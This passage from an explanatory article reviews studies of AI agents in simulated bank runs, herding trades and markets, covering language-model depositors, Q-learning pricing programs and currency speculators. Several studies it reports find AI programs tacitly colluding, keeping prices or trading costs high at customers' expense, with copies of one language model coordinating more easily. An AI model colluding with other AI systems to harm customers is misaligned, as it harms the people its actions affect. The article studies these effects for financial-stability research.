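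Real AI investors may be closer to that second case than to the experiment. Copies of one language model that read the same fund report would tend to misjudge the fund in the same way. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) lists common data among the ways AI worsens existing weaknesses in the financial system. Morris and Shin point out that public news can have a larger effect than its content seems to justify, because each investor knows the others have seen it too. As the errors of AI investors overlap more, private signals can do less to determine which equilibrium the investors choose.

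## Other language models in simulated bank runs

Language models appear safer than Q-learning investors in the ECB paper, but its published language-model results all come from DeepSeek's R1 model, which made a single decision about a fund that nobody had yet left. Other researchers have used different models as depositors in simulated banks that weaken as depositors leave, and most of those banks failed.

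### Two OpenAI models in the draft

Before switching to R1, Anand and colleagues ran the fund game with OpenAI's 4o-mini, which answers directly, and o3-mini, which reasons internally before answering. In some versions, the prompt began with a short recap of the previous round's redemptions and payoffs.

Without the recap, 4o-mini behaved much like the Q-learning investors in the fund that could not default. All copies redeemed until the fundamental came close to the coin-toss threshold, and then nearly all stayed. With the recap, redemptions fell more gradually, over a band about five percentage points wider. The draft is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. According to its text, the recap made investors less eager to leave at the first sign of weakness, but according to the figure captions, it made them more cautious, and they still redeemed at higher fundamentals.

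The researchers also prompted 4o-mini to reason before deciding. It first wrote an analysis of the game without making a decision, then used that analysis to decide in response to a second prompt. With the recap, redemptions declined even more gradually, but without it they jumped up and down above θ = 0.5. Written reasoning may have given the copies more ways to differ, as it seems to have done with R1.

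Illiquidity mattered more than memory, at least for o3-mini. When selling assets cost little (λ = 0.05), every copy redeemed below a fundamental of about 0.51 and almost none did above it. The payoffs largely explain this apparent coordination, because the intermediate range in such a fund runs only from 0.50 to 0.54. At λ = 0.35, where the range extends to 0.97, full runs continued up to about 0.60. Above that, redemptions declined unevenly and approached zero only beyond 0.85, with occasional partial runs in which 40–50% of investors left.

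The draft explains o3-mini's larger response to illiquidity as greater sensitivity to the cost of selling assets. A simpler explanation is that o3-mini calculated better. Its switching point moved by about eight percentage points, close to the seven to nine by which the theoretical thresholds move, while 4o-mini's moved only about half as far.

According to the draft, every model tested, not only R1, failed to coordinate somewhere in the intermediate range when the fund was very illiquid.

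### A bank that weakens as depositors leave

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven recent models in a set of simulations called FRAIL. In the bank-run simulation, 15 copies of one model each hold a deposit of about 1 and decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw it. Withdrawing pays 1, while staying to the end pays 1.114 if the bank survives.

The bank starts with 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets. An asset returns 1.131 at the end but 0.85 if the bank sells it early. After each round, the simulation compares the eventual value of the bank's remaining assets with what the bank has promised the remaining depositors. If the assets fall short, the bank fails, and those depositors share the proceeds of an immediate sale.

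Withdrawals do no harm until the bank runs out of cash. After that, each one reduces the bank's surplus of about 1.6 by about 0.22, so the bank fails once depositors have withdrawn 8.48 units. With equal deposits, the bank survives if eight depositors leave but fails if nine do, and the other six then get about 0.82 each.

This makes the bank about as fragile as the ECB paper's fund at θ = 0.575. At that value, staying pays 1.15 if no one else redeems, but it stops being worthwhile once just over 17 of the 29 other active investors (59%) redeem. This θ is near the bottom of the intermediate range, where copies of R1 also disagreed. The ECB paper therefore gives no reason to expect language models to keep a bank like this one safe.

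Fu and colleagues ran the simulation five times with each model, and the bank failed in 27 of the 35 runs (77%). They also tested a borrower who depends on eight lenders renewing their loans, and the borrower failed in 29 of 35 runs (83%). The table shows how many of each model's five runs ended in survival, first when participants could not make commitments to one another and then when they could join coalitions.

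| Model | Bank | Bank with coalition | Borrower | Borrower with coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Five runs per model are too few to rank the models precisely. Under the paper's 95% intervals, a model whose bank failed in every run could still have a true survival rate as high as 43%. But DeepSeek's interval starts at 57%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between it and the four models whose banks failed every time.

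### The DeepSeek exception

DeepSeek's perfect record in FRAIL is hard to connect with the ECB paper, because FRAIL used V4.1-flash and the ECB paper used an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-0528. FRAIL ran V4.1-flash at low reasoning effort because at high effort it often failed to finish thinking within the word limit. The other models ran at their default effort or adjusted it themselves. The perfect record could therefore come from the model or from the shorter deliberation. Running V4.1-flash at high effort with a larger limit would help to separate the two.

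The same model also lost all five borrower runs, perhaps partly because the borrower is much more fragile than the bank. Its loans come due in four waves, starting in round 1, but its first assets don't mature until round 4, and before then it can sell them for only 70% of their face value. Under the paper's rules, any two of its eight lenders can make it insolvent by demanding repayment before round 4, while the threshold for the bank is nine out of 15. Of the 29 failures, 26 came before that round. The model's results could therefore differ between the two institutions even if its general caution stayed the same.

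### How small doubts become withdrawals

In the ECB experiment, R1 had to answer "redeem" or "stay". FRAIL's depositors state a probability of withdrawing, from 0 to 100%, and the simulation uses it to draw their action at random. A depositor with a 5% probability of withdrawing would count as "stay" in the ECB experiment, but in FRAIL it leaves one time in 20 and, if it stays, faces the same draw in the next round.

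Suppose every depositor states the same probability in all 12 rounds and ignores what the others do. With equal deposits, the results would be:

| Stated probability per round | Expected share of depositors gone | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31% | 2% |
| 5% | 46% | 20% |
| 7% | 58% | 55% |
| 10% | 72% | 90% |

A depositor with a 10% chance of withdrawing in each round would probably describe itself as committed to the bank, yet 15 such depositors would nearly always cause the bank to fail. Withdrawal is permanent, while a depositor that stays must decide again in the next round, so a single unlucky draw in 12 is enough to make it leave. The depositors can't adjust for this because the prompt doesn't state the number of rounds.

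The depositors in FRAIL also react to one another. The first few withdrawals, even accidental ones, appear in the next prompt as lower cash reserves and a higher share of deposits withdrawn. The prompt then includes the reminder "Heavy redemptions in previous rounds may indicate elevated risk." Fu and colleagues report that the average stated probability of withdrawal rose towards 53% over the simulation. By then, most depositors would probably have left even if the simulation had taken each depositor's more likely action.

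The results under easier conditions also suggest that random draws do not fully explain the failures. The researchers raised the return on the bank's assets from 1.131 to 1.18 and its starting cash from 1.125 to 1.5. If nothing else changed, the bank could then survive 11 of its 15 depositors leaving. It still failed in 17 of 20 simulations with four of the models, compared with 19 of 20 under the original conditions. Constant doubts would have to average about 12% per round to produce that many withdrawals, so the depositors' doubts must have become serious.

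Some of the alarm may come from the prompt. R1's prompt set the goal of maximising its return, whereas the FRAIL prompt describes the model as "simulating the behavior of a single depositor" and sets no goal. A model could reasonably take that as a request to imitate a nervous person. The reminder about heavy redemptions also encourages alarm, although it is accurate, since withdrawals do weaken this bank. Fu and colleagues did not test a prompt without these features, but they mention having depositors choose an action directly as a possible robustness check.

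### What coalitions changed

When depositors could form a coalition, bank failures fell from 77% to 26%. Members could not withdraw, and leaving the coalition took three rounds. They could see how much money the coalition had committed and could vote to announce the total to everyone else.

This works partly because locked-in deposits can't be withdrawn. The bank fails only if 8.48 of its 15 units leave, so it is safe once 6.52 are locked in. Coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round. The remaining depositors also reported a lower probability of withdrawing, which stayed near 20%, perhaps because they could see or infer that a run was becoming less likely. The experiment can't fully separate these effects from the effect of information, because the versions with commitments also gave depositors more up-to-date news.

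All nine remaining failures came from the two GPT models. Having the bank itself ask depositors for unpaid commitments worked almost as well as coalitions, with ten failures in 35 runs. Offering to pay for commitments left 16 failures, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts. The results suggest that early, widespread commitment matters more than how it is organised, which is relevant to official remedies for runs.

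### Depositors who read one another's posts

In FRAIL's basic version, depositors learn about one another only through the bank's figures. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) adds a social network. It simulates Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and First Republic, two American banks that failed in 2023, and a safer regional bank. Each bank has 50 depositors played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. In every round, a depositor sees the bank's finances, an estimate of its default risk, the latest withdrawals and posts by its neighbours in the network. It then withdraws or stays, and can write a post.

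In the main simulation, 81.3% of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5% of insured ones. The difference makes sense because only the uninsured could lose money if the bank failed. The insured rate is more surprising, since insured depositors have no reason to join a run in Diamond and Dybvig's theory. The model's choices may have depended more on alarming news, or on imitating how people behave in a crisis, than on calculating each depositor's losses.

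These rates come from a single simulation, and they don't fit easily with the totals for each bank. SVB lost only 30% of its deposits, although about 93% of its depositors were uninsured. This is probably because the rates count depositors who tried to leave, while the totals count money the bank paid out. The simulation pays out at most 10% of deposits per round and closes SVB once more than 25% has gone. Three rounds at the limit would give exactly 30%. First Republic closes at 35% and lost 40%, which fits four such rounds. In the real run on SVB, 24% left before regulators closed the bank, and Rajan and Ruaño regard the simulated 30% as a better match for this than the predictions of standard theory. But the payout limit and the closing rule may have produced the 30% almost regardless of what the depositors wanted.

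SVB's failure is also unsurprising, because a script raised its default risk during the simulation. Whether the panic spread to First Republic is more informative. In a larger set of simulations, First Republic failed in 20% of runs when the two banks shared some depositors but had no other link. Adding social networks within the banks raised this to 65%, and letting news about SVB affect First Republic directly raised it to 85%. The networks alone produced failures in 5% of runs.

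Rajan and Ruaño then replaced the language model with a simple formula that combined the bank's finances, social signals and recent withdrawals. Withdrawals were slightly lower, but the banks failed in the same order and contagion began to spread rapidly at about the same point. They conclude that the mechanism comes from the structure of the simulation. The study is therefore better evidence about how panic spreads through networks than about whether language models are prone to panic.

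Before the paper's main simulation, GPT-4.1-mini was tested by itself on the first decision of a bank-run game that researchers had already run with people. It chose between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer one with a lower return, then decided whether to withdraw early. The model mostly waited when the fragile bank's vulnerability was low or medium, and early withdrawals became common mainly when vulnerability was high. The same model took part in runs in the long simulation, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to attribute the change to repetition alone.

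The two bank simulations are not fully independent, because FRAIL's bank has the same asset return, deposit yield, early-sale price and cash ratio as Rajan and Ruaño's theoretical calculations for SVB. Both studies are in effect about one unusually fragile bank. FRAIL's easier conditions are the main evidence that the failures do not depend on those exact numbers.

### Traders who ignore the crowd

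Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They repeated an experiment on herding, where traders ignore their own information and copy the majority, but replaced the original 32 finance professionals with language models. The Federal Reserve published the paper in its discussion series, with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own.

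The traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier traders did. In the first version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so following one's own signal is always best. The four language models did so in 61% of decisions on average, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the second version, the price reacts too slowly to earlier trades, so copying others is sometimes profitable. The models still followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals, and the models never herded in either version.

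Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational", which makes the 97% sound better than it is. In the second version, herding would have been more profitable in about 37% of decisions, but the models never herded in those cases. They mostly valued the asset using only their own signal. In one example from Hansen and Lee's 2026 slides, four of the five previous trades had been purchases and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30 and decided to sell. Hansen and Lee put its value at 83 after taking the earlier trades into account, so the model should have bought.

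The averages also don't show the large differences between models. In the first version, Llama 3 followed its signals in 98% of decisions, while Claude 3.5 and Amazon's Nova Pro did so in under 40%, less often than the professionals. These two models more often followed one of the two possible signals and declined to trade on the other. When the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected.

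The models herded when the prompt told them that herding was the best choice. In the second version, models given this prompt copied the majority in 47% of decisions and earned about four times as much on average. A firm that tunes a model for profit could therefore remove the independence that made the original result reassuring.

Even without such tuning, the result doesn't carry over directly to bank runs. Earlier trades in this experiment matter because they reveal information, whereas withdrawals in a run reduce what is left for those who stay. A depositor who ignored the crowd would help to keep a bank stable but might lose money. R1 took the crowd into account in the fund game, where the formula made the cost of other people's redemptions explicit. So did the depositors in FRAIL, whose prompt pointed out that heavy withdrawals could mean danger. Whether a language model takes account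 of other people's actions seems to depend a good deal on whether the prompt explains why they matter.

Evidence from trading is also mixed. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language models in simulated asset markets, concludes that these markets can behave in many different ways and that it is hard to know whether a speculative bubble will arise.

### The roles of the model and of repeated play

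These experiments don't support a general claim that language models are less prone to runs than other investors. The ECB paper supports the narrower claim that default risk did not deter R1 when the prompt gave the exact odds. FRAIL does not contradict this, because its assets always pay in full if the bank keeps them to the end. The failures in FRAIL concern what a model expects other depositors to do, which R1 could not reliably predict either.

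The choice of model clearly matters. In FRAIL's bank, seven models faced the same rules and prompt, and the number of runs the bank survived ranged from none to all five, depending on the model. But DeepSeek's results reversed between the bank and the borrower, so a model that does well in one setting may not be safe in another. Newer models were not reliably safer. The basic bank failed in every run with the two GPT-5.6 models, while the much older o3-mini coordinated almost perfectly in a liquid fund, although that was a far easier task.

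Repeated play is also a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is less direct. Only the ECB paper's draft added memory of past rounds without changing the rest of the game, and this mostly made the switch from redeeming to staying more gradual. However, the fund in that game started every round with no losses from earlier ones. In FRAIL, the bank never recovers what it loses in early sales, so one depositor's exit gives the others a real reason to leave later. These accumulating losses may therefore matter more than memory.

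Researchers could test this with the FRAIL code by restoring the bank's balance sheet after each round while still showing depositors how many had left. If most banks then survived, lasting damage to the balance sheet would be the main cause. If depositors still withdrew, the models would be reacting to the news of withdrawals itself. Running R1 in the original FRAIL bank would be just as useful, because no one has yet tested the same model in both games.

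## Q-learning in price setting, trading and currency attacks

Economists who put several Q-learning programs into one simulated market have mostly worried that the programs would earn too much. The programs often stop competing with one another and earn more than they would in equilibrium, at the expense of customers or other traders. In the fund that could default, the Q-learning investors also departed from the equilibrium but earned less than they could have, a difference that Anand and colleagues point out. Much of the extra profit in the earlier markets seems to come from the same kind of mistake, however, which makes their result less surprising.

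### Two pricing programs that stop competing

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the best-known of these experiments in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In each round, two Q-learning programs each set the price for one firm. A firm that charges less than its rival wins only some of the rival's customers. Making one unit costs 1. In the equilibrium of a single round, both firms would charge about 1.47, while a single owner of both would charge about 1.93.

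Each program picks from 15 prices. It remembers both firms' prices from the previous round, which gives its table 225 rows, and it weights future profits almost as heavily as current ones. It can therefore learn to respond to a rival's price cut, and to avoid a cut that its rival would respond to. The Q-learning investors in the fund had no such memory of the previous round.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market. The average price settled at about 1.78, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Under the game's demand formula, each firm earns about 0.22 per round at the competitive price, 0.32 at 1.78 and 0.34 at the monopoly price, so the programs captured most of the extra profit available. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar share, about 85%.

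At a price of 1.78, each firm has a short-term reason to undercut its rival. If it cut its price to 1.60 while the rival stayed at 1.78, it would earn 0.35 in that round and the rival would earn 0.23. To find out what prevents this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The rival cut its own price in response, and then both prices climbed back. In the 2026 replication, the rival's price fell by 0.30 on average, roughly to the competitive level, and prices recovered in about five rounds. Undercutting brought in an extra 0.035 at first but cost 0.208 afterwards, and it lost money overall in 92% of the pairs.

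Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a scheme of reward and punishment. If they are right, prices are high because the programs have learned to collude, not just because they have failed to compete.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso doubt it. They switched off learning and tested the finished programs in other ways. When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival nearly always cut its price, much as it had after an undercut, even though a price rise helps the rival and leaves nothing to punish. They also calculated the most profitable plan against each program's fixed table. This plan, which anticipates the rival's reactions instead of making one cut and going back, earned 17.5% more on average than carrying on as before. In five pairs that they trained until the strategies were stable, as in the original study, the gain was 10.4%.

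The response therefore protects high prices against clumsy cheating, but not against well-planned cheating. The programs don't find the better plan because they have almost stopped exploring by the time prices settle.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, are more willing to call the response punishment. In their tests, the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much as the cheater had, while a firm maximizing only its next-round profit would have cut its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times as much. The two audits don't really conflict, since both find that a single cut loses money, but they differ over how much a threat has to deter before it counts as enforcement.

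The programs' high prices also depend on which programs they trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, still without further learning, 80% of the markup above the competitive price disappeared.

### Traders who hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, moved the question to financial markets. Their model builds on Albert Kyle's 1985 model. A few speculators know what an asset is worth, while other traders add noise by trading for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and uses it to set the price. The more a speculator buys, the higher it pushes the price it pays.

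Two speculators would each earn more if both traded less, but each can gain at the other's expense by trading more. In Tran and Yu's version, each orders 0.71 units per unit of the asset's value in equilibrium. If they acted as a cartel, each would order 0.53 units and earn an eighth more.

Dou and colleagues found that speculators using reinforcement learning hold back without any agreement or communication, and that two mechanisms can produce this. One is a price-trigger strategy, in which the speculators trade aggressively after a suspicious price movement, making cheating unprofitable. The other is a bias in what they learn from experience. According to Yang (2025), discussing *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, the trigger strategy appears when the market has little noise and the learning bias when it has a lot. That makes sense, because noise makes it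 harder to detect who is cheating and to learn payoffs.

The bias works against large orders. Noise moves the price, which changes a trader's profit in proportion to its order. When the asset is worth 1, the equilibrium order of 0.71 earns 0.24 on average, but noise alone typically moves that profit by 0.33 in either direction. A few unlucky rounds can make a large order look worse than a small one, and the program then avoids large orders because of the hot stove effect.

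Tran and Yu tested for both mechanisms. With substantial noise, their Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from equilibrium to cartel behaviour. When the researchers forced one trader to order more, its rival did not react, and the deviating trader gained an extra 23% of a round's equilibrium profit. Traders that counted only current-round profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, ordered even less than a cartel would. The bias disappeared when the traders could also update their estimates for orders they had not placed.

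In a low-noise market, the rival responded to more aggressive trading, but the deviation was still profitable. A price-trigger strategy requires a stronger response, though this result comes from only one such market. The evidence for biased learning is much stronger, because removing the bias changed the result.

This distinction matters because economists use "collusion" in two senses. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the word for any price above the competitive level, but notes a narrower sense in which firms must sustain such prices jointly. The outcome in the noisy trading market counts as collusion only in the broad sense.

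### Market makers who don't undercut

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) studied Q-learning programs that act as market makers, quoting prices at which clients can trade a risky asset. Some clients may know more about the asset than the market maker does, so those who accept a price tend to be the ones for whom it is a bargain, which economists call adverse selection. The *Review of Financial Studies* published the paper in 2026.

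The programs learned to allow for adverse selection but charged a markup above the competitive price. The markup was larger when they received noisier feedback about what a price earned on average, and fell as the number of market makers rose. It was also larger when there was no adverse selection, the opposite of what the equilibrium predicts. Colliard explains in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* that noise makes it hard for the programs to tell whether a price cut is profitable, and that they stop exploring too soon.

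Colliard's seminar abstract for *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* summarises an earlier version of the experiments, in which a market-making program with no competitors made a different mistake. It failed to find its most profitable price and charged less than the monopoly price.

### A currency attack with two speculators

*AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) is the closest predecessor of the fund experiment. In it, two Q-learning speculators decide whether to attack a currency whose exchange rate a government is trying to hold fixed. Attacking costs 18. Each attacker receives an amount equal to the pressure on the currency if the attack succeeds, and nothing if it fails. Not attacking pays 0. A lone attack succeeds only if the pressure is at least 100, while a joint attack succeeds at any pressure above 0.

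The currency attack game has two equilibria, one with a crisis and one without, when pressure is between 18 and 100. Yang gives the range as 0 to 100, but below 18 even a successful attack loses money. Within the range, each speculator wants to attack only if the other does, so attacking has the same strategic complementarity as redeeming from the fund. A speculator who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or not expects an attack to earn half the pressure minus 18, which is positive when pressure is above 36.

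The learned behaviour switched at about that point. The speculators learned in 1,000 sessions at each level of pressure, which stayed fixed during a session. Crises were rare below 36 and nearly certain well above it. In theory, a crisis can occur at any level from 18 to 100, so Q-learning settled on one equilibrium at each level, as it did in the fund without default risk, and it was the one a coin-toss belief predicts. With only one opponent, the different versions of that belief all give 36, so the results don't distinguish between them here either.

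Yang then let the pressure vary and gave each speculator a private signal of it. The table shows the signal above which speculators attacked, along with the learning rate, α, and results Yang quotes from Szkup and Trevino's experiment with people.

| Typical error in the signal | Theory | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 41.3 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 35.6 | 37.3 | 41.8 | 27.6 |
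| 10 | 28.3 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 51.5 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 26.8 | 37.2 | 63.2 | 35.8 |

Yang's main results use the slow rate of 0.01. With the noisiest signals, the AI speculators attack at 27 and people at 36, and Yang concludes that AI makes crises more likely than human traders do when uncertainty is high. But at a rate of 0.1, which Anand and colleagues use in the fund, the AI speculators wait until 63 and so make a crisis less likely than people do.

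Once signals are noisy, the speculators are more cautious than theory predicts at every learning rate. Yang notes that each could earn more by attacking at lower signals. The hot stove effect can explain this caution, with failed attacks playing the role of defaults. In the 2025 discussion, Yang therefore cites the currency experiment as a case where Q-learning avoids crises, although the paper's abstract emphasises that it can trigger them.

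Yang's conclusion that the speculators chase irrelevant news is less convincing. When the only signal was a random number that both could see, they attacked regardless of its value, which suggests they ignored it. Pressure averages 50 in these simulations, so two speculators who always attack earn more than 30 per round, and attacking every time is the sensible choice for someone with no information.

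### Why the same caution has opposite results

In all these noisy settings, the programs tend to avoid the action whose payoff varies more. Whether this makes them richer or poorer as a group depends on how that action affects the other programs.

| Setting | Action the programs avoid | Effect of that action on the other programs | Result of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Large orders | Reduces their profits | Better off than in equilibrium |
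| Market making | Price cuts | Takes their business | Better off |
| Currency attack | Attacking | Helps their attacks succeed | Miss profitable attacks |
| Fund with default risk | Staying | Spares them selling costs | Worse off |

A trader that mistakenly places smaller orders leaves more profit for its rivals. If every trader does this, each loses a little from its own caution but gains more from everyone else's. In a fund, an investor who leaves imposes selling costs on those who stay, so when all investors make the mistake of leaving, each exit adds to the losses.

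This also qualifies the contrast Anand and colleagues draw. They write that programs in the earlier studies choose actions that are "privately beneficial", while investors in the fund do not. But in the noisy trading market, a single trader would have earned more by trading harder, so its restraint was a mistake, as redeeming at θ = 0.80 was for an investor. The traders did well because their rivals made the same mistake. Programs acting alone had no rivals whose mistakes could help them. The lone market maker earned less than it could have, as did the lone investor in the draft of the ECB paper.

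The same bias can help or harm everyone else. Clients pay the market makers' markup, but a government defending its currency benefits when the bias keeps speculators from attacking. Q-learning therefore does not make finance unstable in general. It pushes towards whatever outcome the safer action produces, which in a fund means investors leaving.

A single mechanism, noisy estimates that the program no longer corrects, can explain most of these results. The best evidence comes from trading, where restraint persisted without the threat of punishment, and where updating the estimates for untried orders removed the bias. If the same change stopped the fund's investors from redeeming above the no-redemption bound, that would be strong evidence that the same mechanism causes those redemptions.

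Price setting fits less well. Demand in Calvano and colleagues' market has no random shocks, so a program's payoffs vary only because its rival's prices do. The programs also remember past prices and respond to them. Like the fund investors, however, they stop testing alternatives, so wrong beliefs persist even where there was little noise to cause them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. In a related theoretical result, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives a bound for how firms lock in high prices. The bound rises as exploration falls and as the learning rate rises.

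The early random phase largely decides which equilibrium the programs reach in the fund without default risk and in Yang's currency attack. In price setting, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that this phase can't produce collusion by itself, because a rival that sets prices at random can't punish anyone. The programs have to learn to keep prices high as exploration fades.

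### Do the results depend on simple algorithms?

Critics have good reasons to doubt that these simulations describe real markets. Most of the simulations use tables of Q-values, and according to the 2024 paper on online optimisation, there is no evidence that firms widely use this algorithm to set prices. Training is also slow. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about a million rounds, which would take 114 years at one price change an hour. If the fund's investors made one decision per trading day, their half a million episodes would take about 2,000 years. A firm could train its program in a simulator instead, but Yang questions whether traders train offline for that long, and notes that market conditions probably change between episodes.

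The settings can change the size of an effect or even its direction. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the range of prices and the amount of training fixed but divided the range more finely. With 15 possible prices, the programs set prices 64% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. With 200, that fell to 23%. In Yang's work, changing the learning rate reversed the comparison with people, and the default-risk result in the fund also depends heavily on the learning rate.

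More advanced learning programs can still lead to high prices. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that in 2021 Hettich got results similar to those of Calvano and colleagues using deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table. In a study that *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) reviews, deep Q-learning programs learned to collude faster than table-based ones but made lower profits in the end. When a deep Q-learning program faced a slower table-based one, it exploited its rival instead of colluding.

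Slow learning is not a permanent obstacle to collusive pricing. The 2026 paper on convergence found that a more advanced class of algorithms could learn it much faster than Calvano and colleagues' programs, though only in some runs.

Recent work on trading supports the same conclusion. Lillo and Macrì had two deep Q-learning programs sell the same asset, with each sale pushing down the price for both. The programs' trading costs were lower than in equilibrium. Koulouris and Campajola found that programs achieved these lower costs more often and more persistently when they could see past prices and their own earlier actions. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) builds on both studies and tests what happens when one program departs from the learned pattern. The other program responded in ways that punished the departure. Deep learners may thus be able to learn something closer to real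 enforcement than the table-based traders did, but the pricing audit showed that a punitive response doesn't prove that every profitable deviation would fail.

Language models trained with reinforcement learning can also earn high profits without reacting to deviations. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to trade against copies of itself. In one market it learned to order exactly the value stated in its prompt and earned about 1.15 times the equilibrium profit. Its rival did not react to a deviation. The same kind of training led to roughly competitive prices in the pricing game, so the training method alone does not explain either result.

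Mixing different kinds of AI can break up collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a trained Q-learning program with a language model based on DeepSeek's R1. The pair never reached sustained collusion in runs of up to 1,000 rounds, while two copies of the language model reached it after an average of 195 rounds. Most experiments in this literature, including the ECB paper's, use one kind of program at a time, which probably makes coordination look easier than it would be in a mixed market.

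Simple algorithms let researchers find the cause of a result, and Anand and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it is transparent. In the audits, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could check all 225 situations a pricing program might face and calculate the best reply in each, and Tran and Yu could change one line of the update rule and see the bias disappear. Both exercises would be harder with a large neural network. Goldstein (2026) made a broader case for such simulations at the ECB's annual forum, arguing that systems of several learning programs are hard to analyse in theory and that data on real ones are scarce.

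Goldstein also argued that experiments with AI face fewer doubts about whether they apply outside the laboratory than experiments with people do. This holds only if the program tested resembles the one a firm would use. Student subjects are at least people, but a table with 150 values may have little in common with a commercial trading system.

The deep learning studies examine programs that earn too much by competing too little. None tests whether deep learners abandon a sound investment after a few defaults. They may do so less often than learners that use tables. Deep Q-learning usually stores past experiences and keeps retraining on random samples of them, so five recent defaults would count for less among thousands of older payoffs. A network could also use good results at θ = 0.85 to correct a low estimate at 0.80. But it could spread a mistaken estimate in the same way, and if an investor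 stopped staying in the fund, it would eventually lose its stored records of good payoffs from staying. Replacing the tables in the ECB experiment with small neural networks, and varying how much past experience they store, would show which effect is stronger.

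## AI in real funds, markets and bank deposits

No investor is publicly known to use Q-learning to decide when to leave a fund. Anand and colleagues use it to represent the reinforcement learning in trading programs, which buy and sell assets all day. But most people who redeem fund shares are ordinary savers. U.S. households own nearly nine-tenths of the country's mutual fund assets, according to the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade body. The AI most likely to influence their redemptions is a chatbot they ask for advice or an assistant with access to their accounts.

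### What finance uses AI for

The ECB article describes 60–70% of equity trading as algorithmic trading "based on machine learning", citing *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* by Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues. But trading algorithms can also follow fixed rules, such as those for splitting a pension fund's large order into hundreds of small ones and spreading them over the day. Estimates of this size also predate the recent boom in machine learning. The research firm TABB Group put high-frequency trading alone at about 60% of US share trading in 2009. The 60–70% figure therefore most plausibly covers automated trading of all kinds, with machine learning making up a smaller, unknown part.

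Adrian (2026) said at the ECB's annual forum that models already drive large shares of trading in liquid markets, including high-frequency strategies that rely heavily on machine learning. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that traders did not yet widely use generative AI, which includes large language models, for autonomous trading.

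Surveys by supervisors suggest that financial firms use AI widely but rarely let it act alone. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British firms in 2024, 75% were using AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. That survey predates the current generation of AI agents. It also counted uses rather than money, so a single autonomous trading system could matter more than the 2% figure suggests. The European Securities and Markets Authority found in 2025 that very few EU funds promoted AI as part of their investment strategy, and that managers used language models mainly to help human staff. A report by the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, called for a clearer picture of how much the sector uses AI.

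These surveys are also of limited use here because they ask how managers choose a fund's assets, while the ECB experiment is about investors who might leave the fund.

There is less evidence about those investors. In a 2025 survey of 11,000 retail investors by the broker eToro, 13% said they used tools such as ChatGPT to pick or change their investments. Two economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, worry about "vibe trading", their term for carrying out a chatbot's strategy without checking it. They think it could lead many investors to follow similar strategies and cause more panic selling in a crisis, according to Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis*.

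Unlike the ECB paper's LLM investors, savers who ask a chatbot about their fund can ignore the answer, and they will probably mention their age, their plans or how worried they are. Their prompts will therefore vary much more than the identical ones in the experiment, which could make their decisions vary more too. But alarming news could make them all ask on the same day and in the same worried tone.

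### Evidence of runs on real funds

Runs on funds are better documented than AI investors. Chen, Goldstein and Jiang, whose model the ECB paper simplifies, compared redemptions from US equity funds between 1995 and 2005. As their theory predicts, after poor performance more investors left funds with hard-to-sell assets than left funds with easy-to-sell ones.

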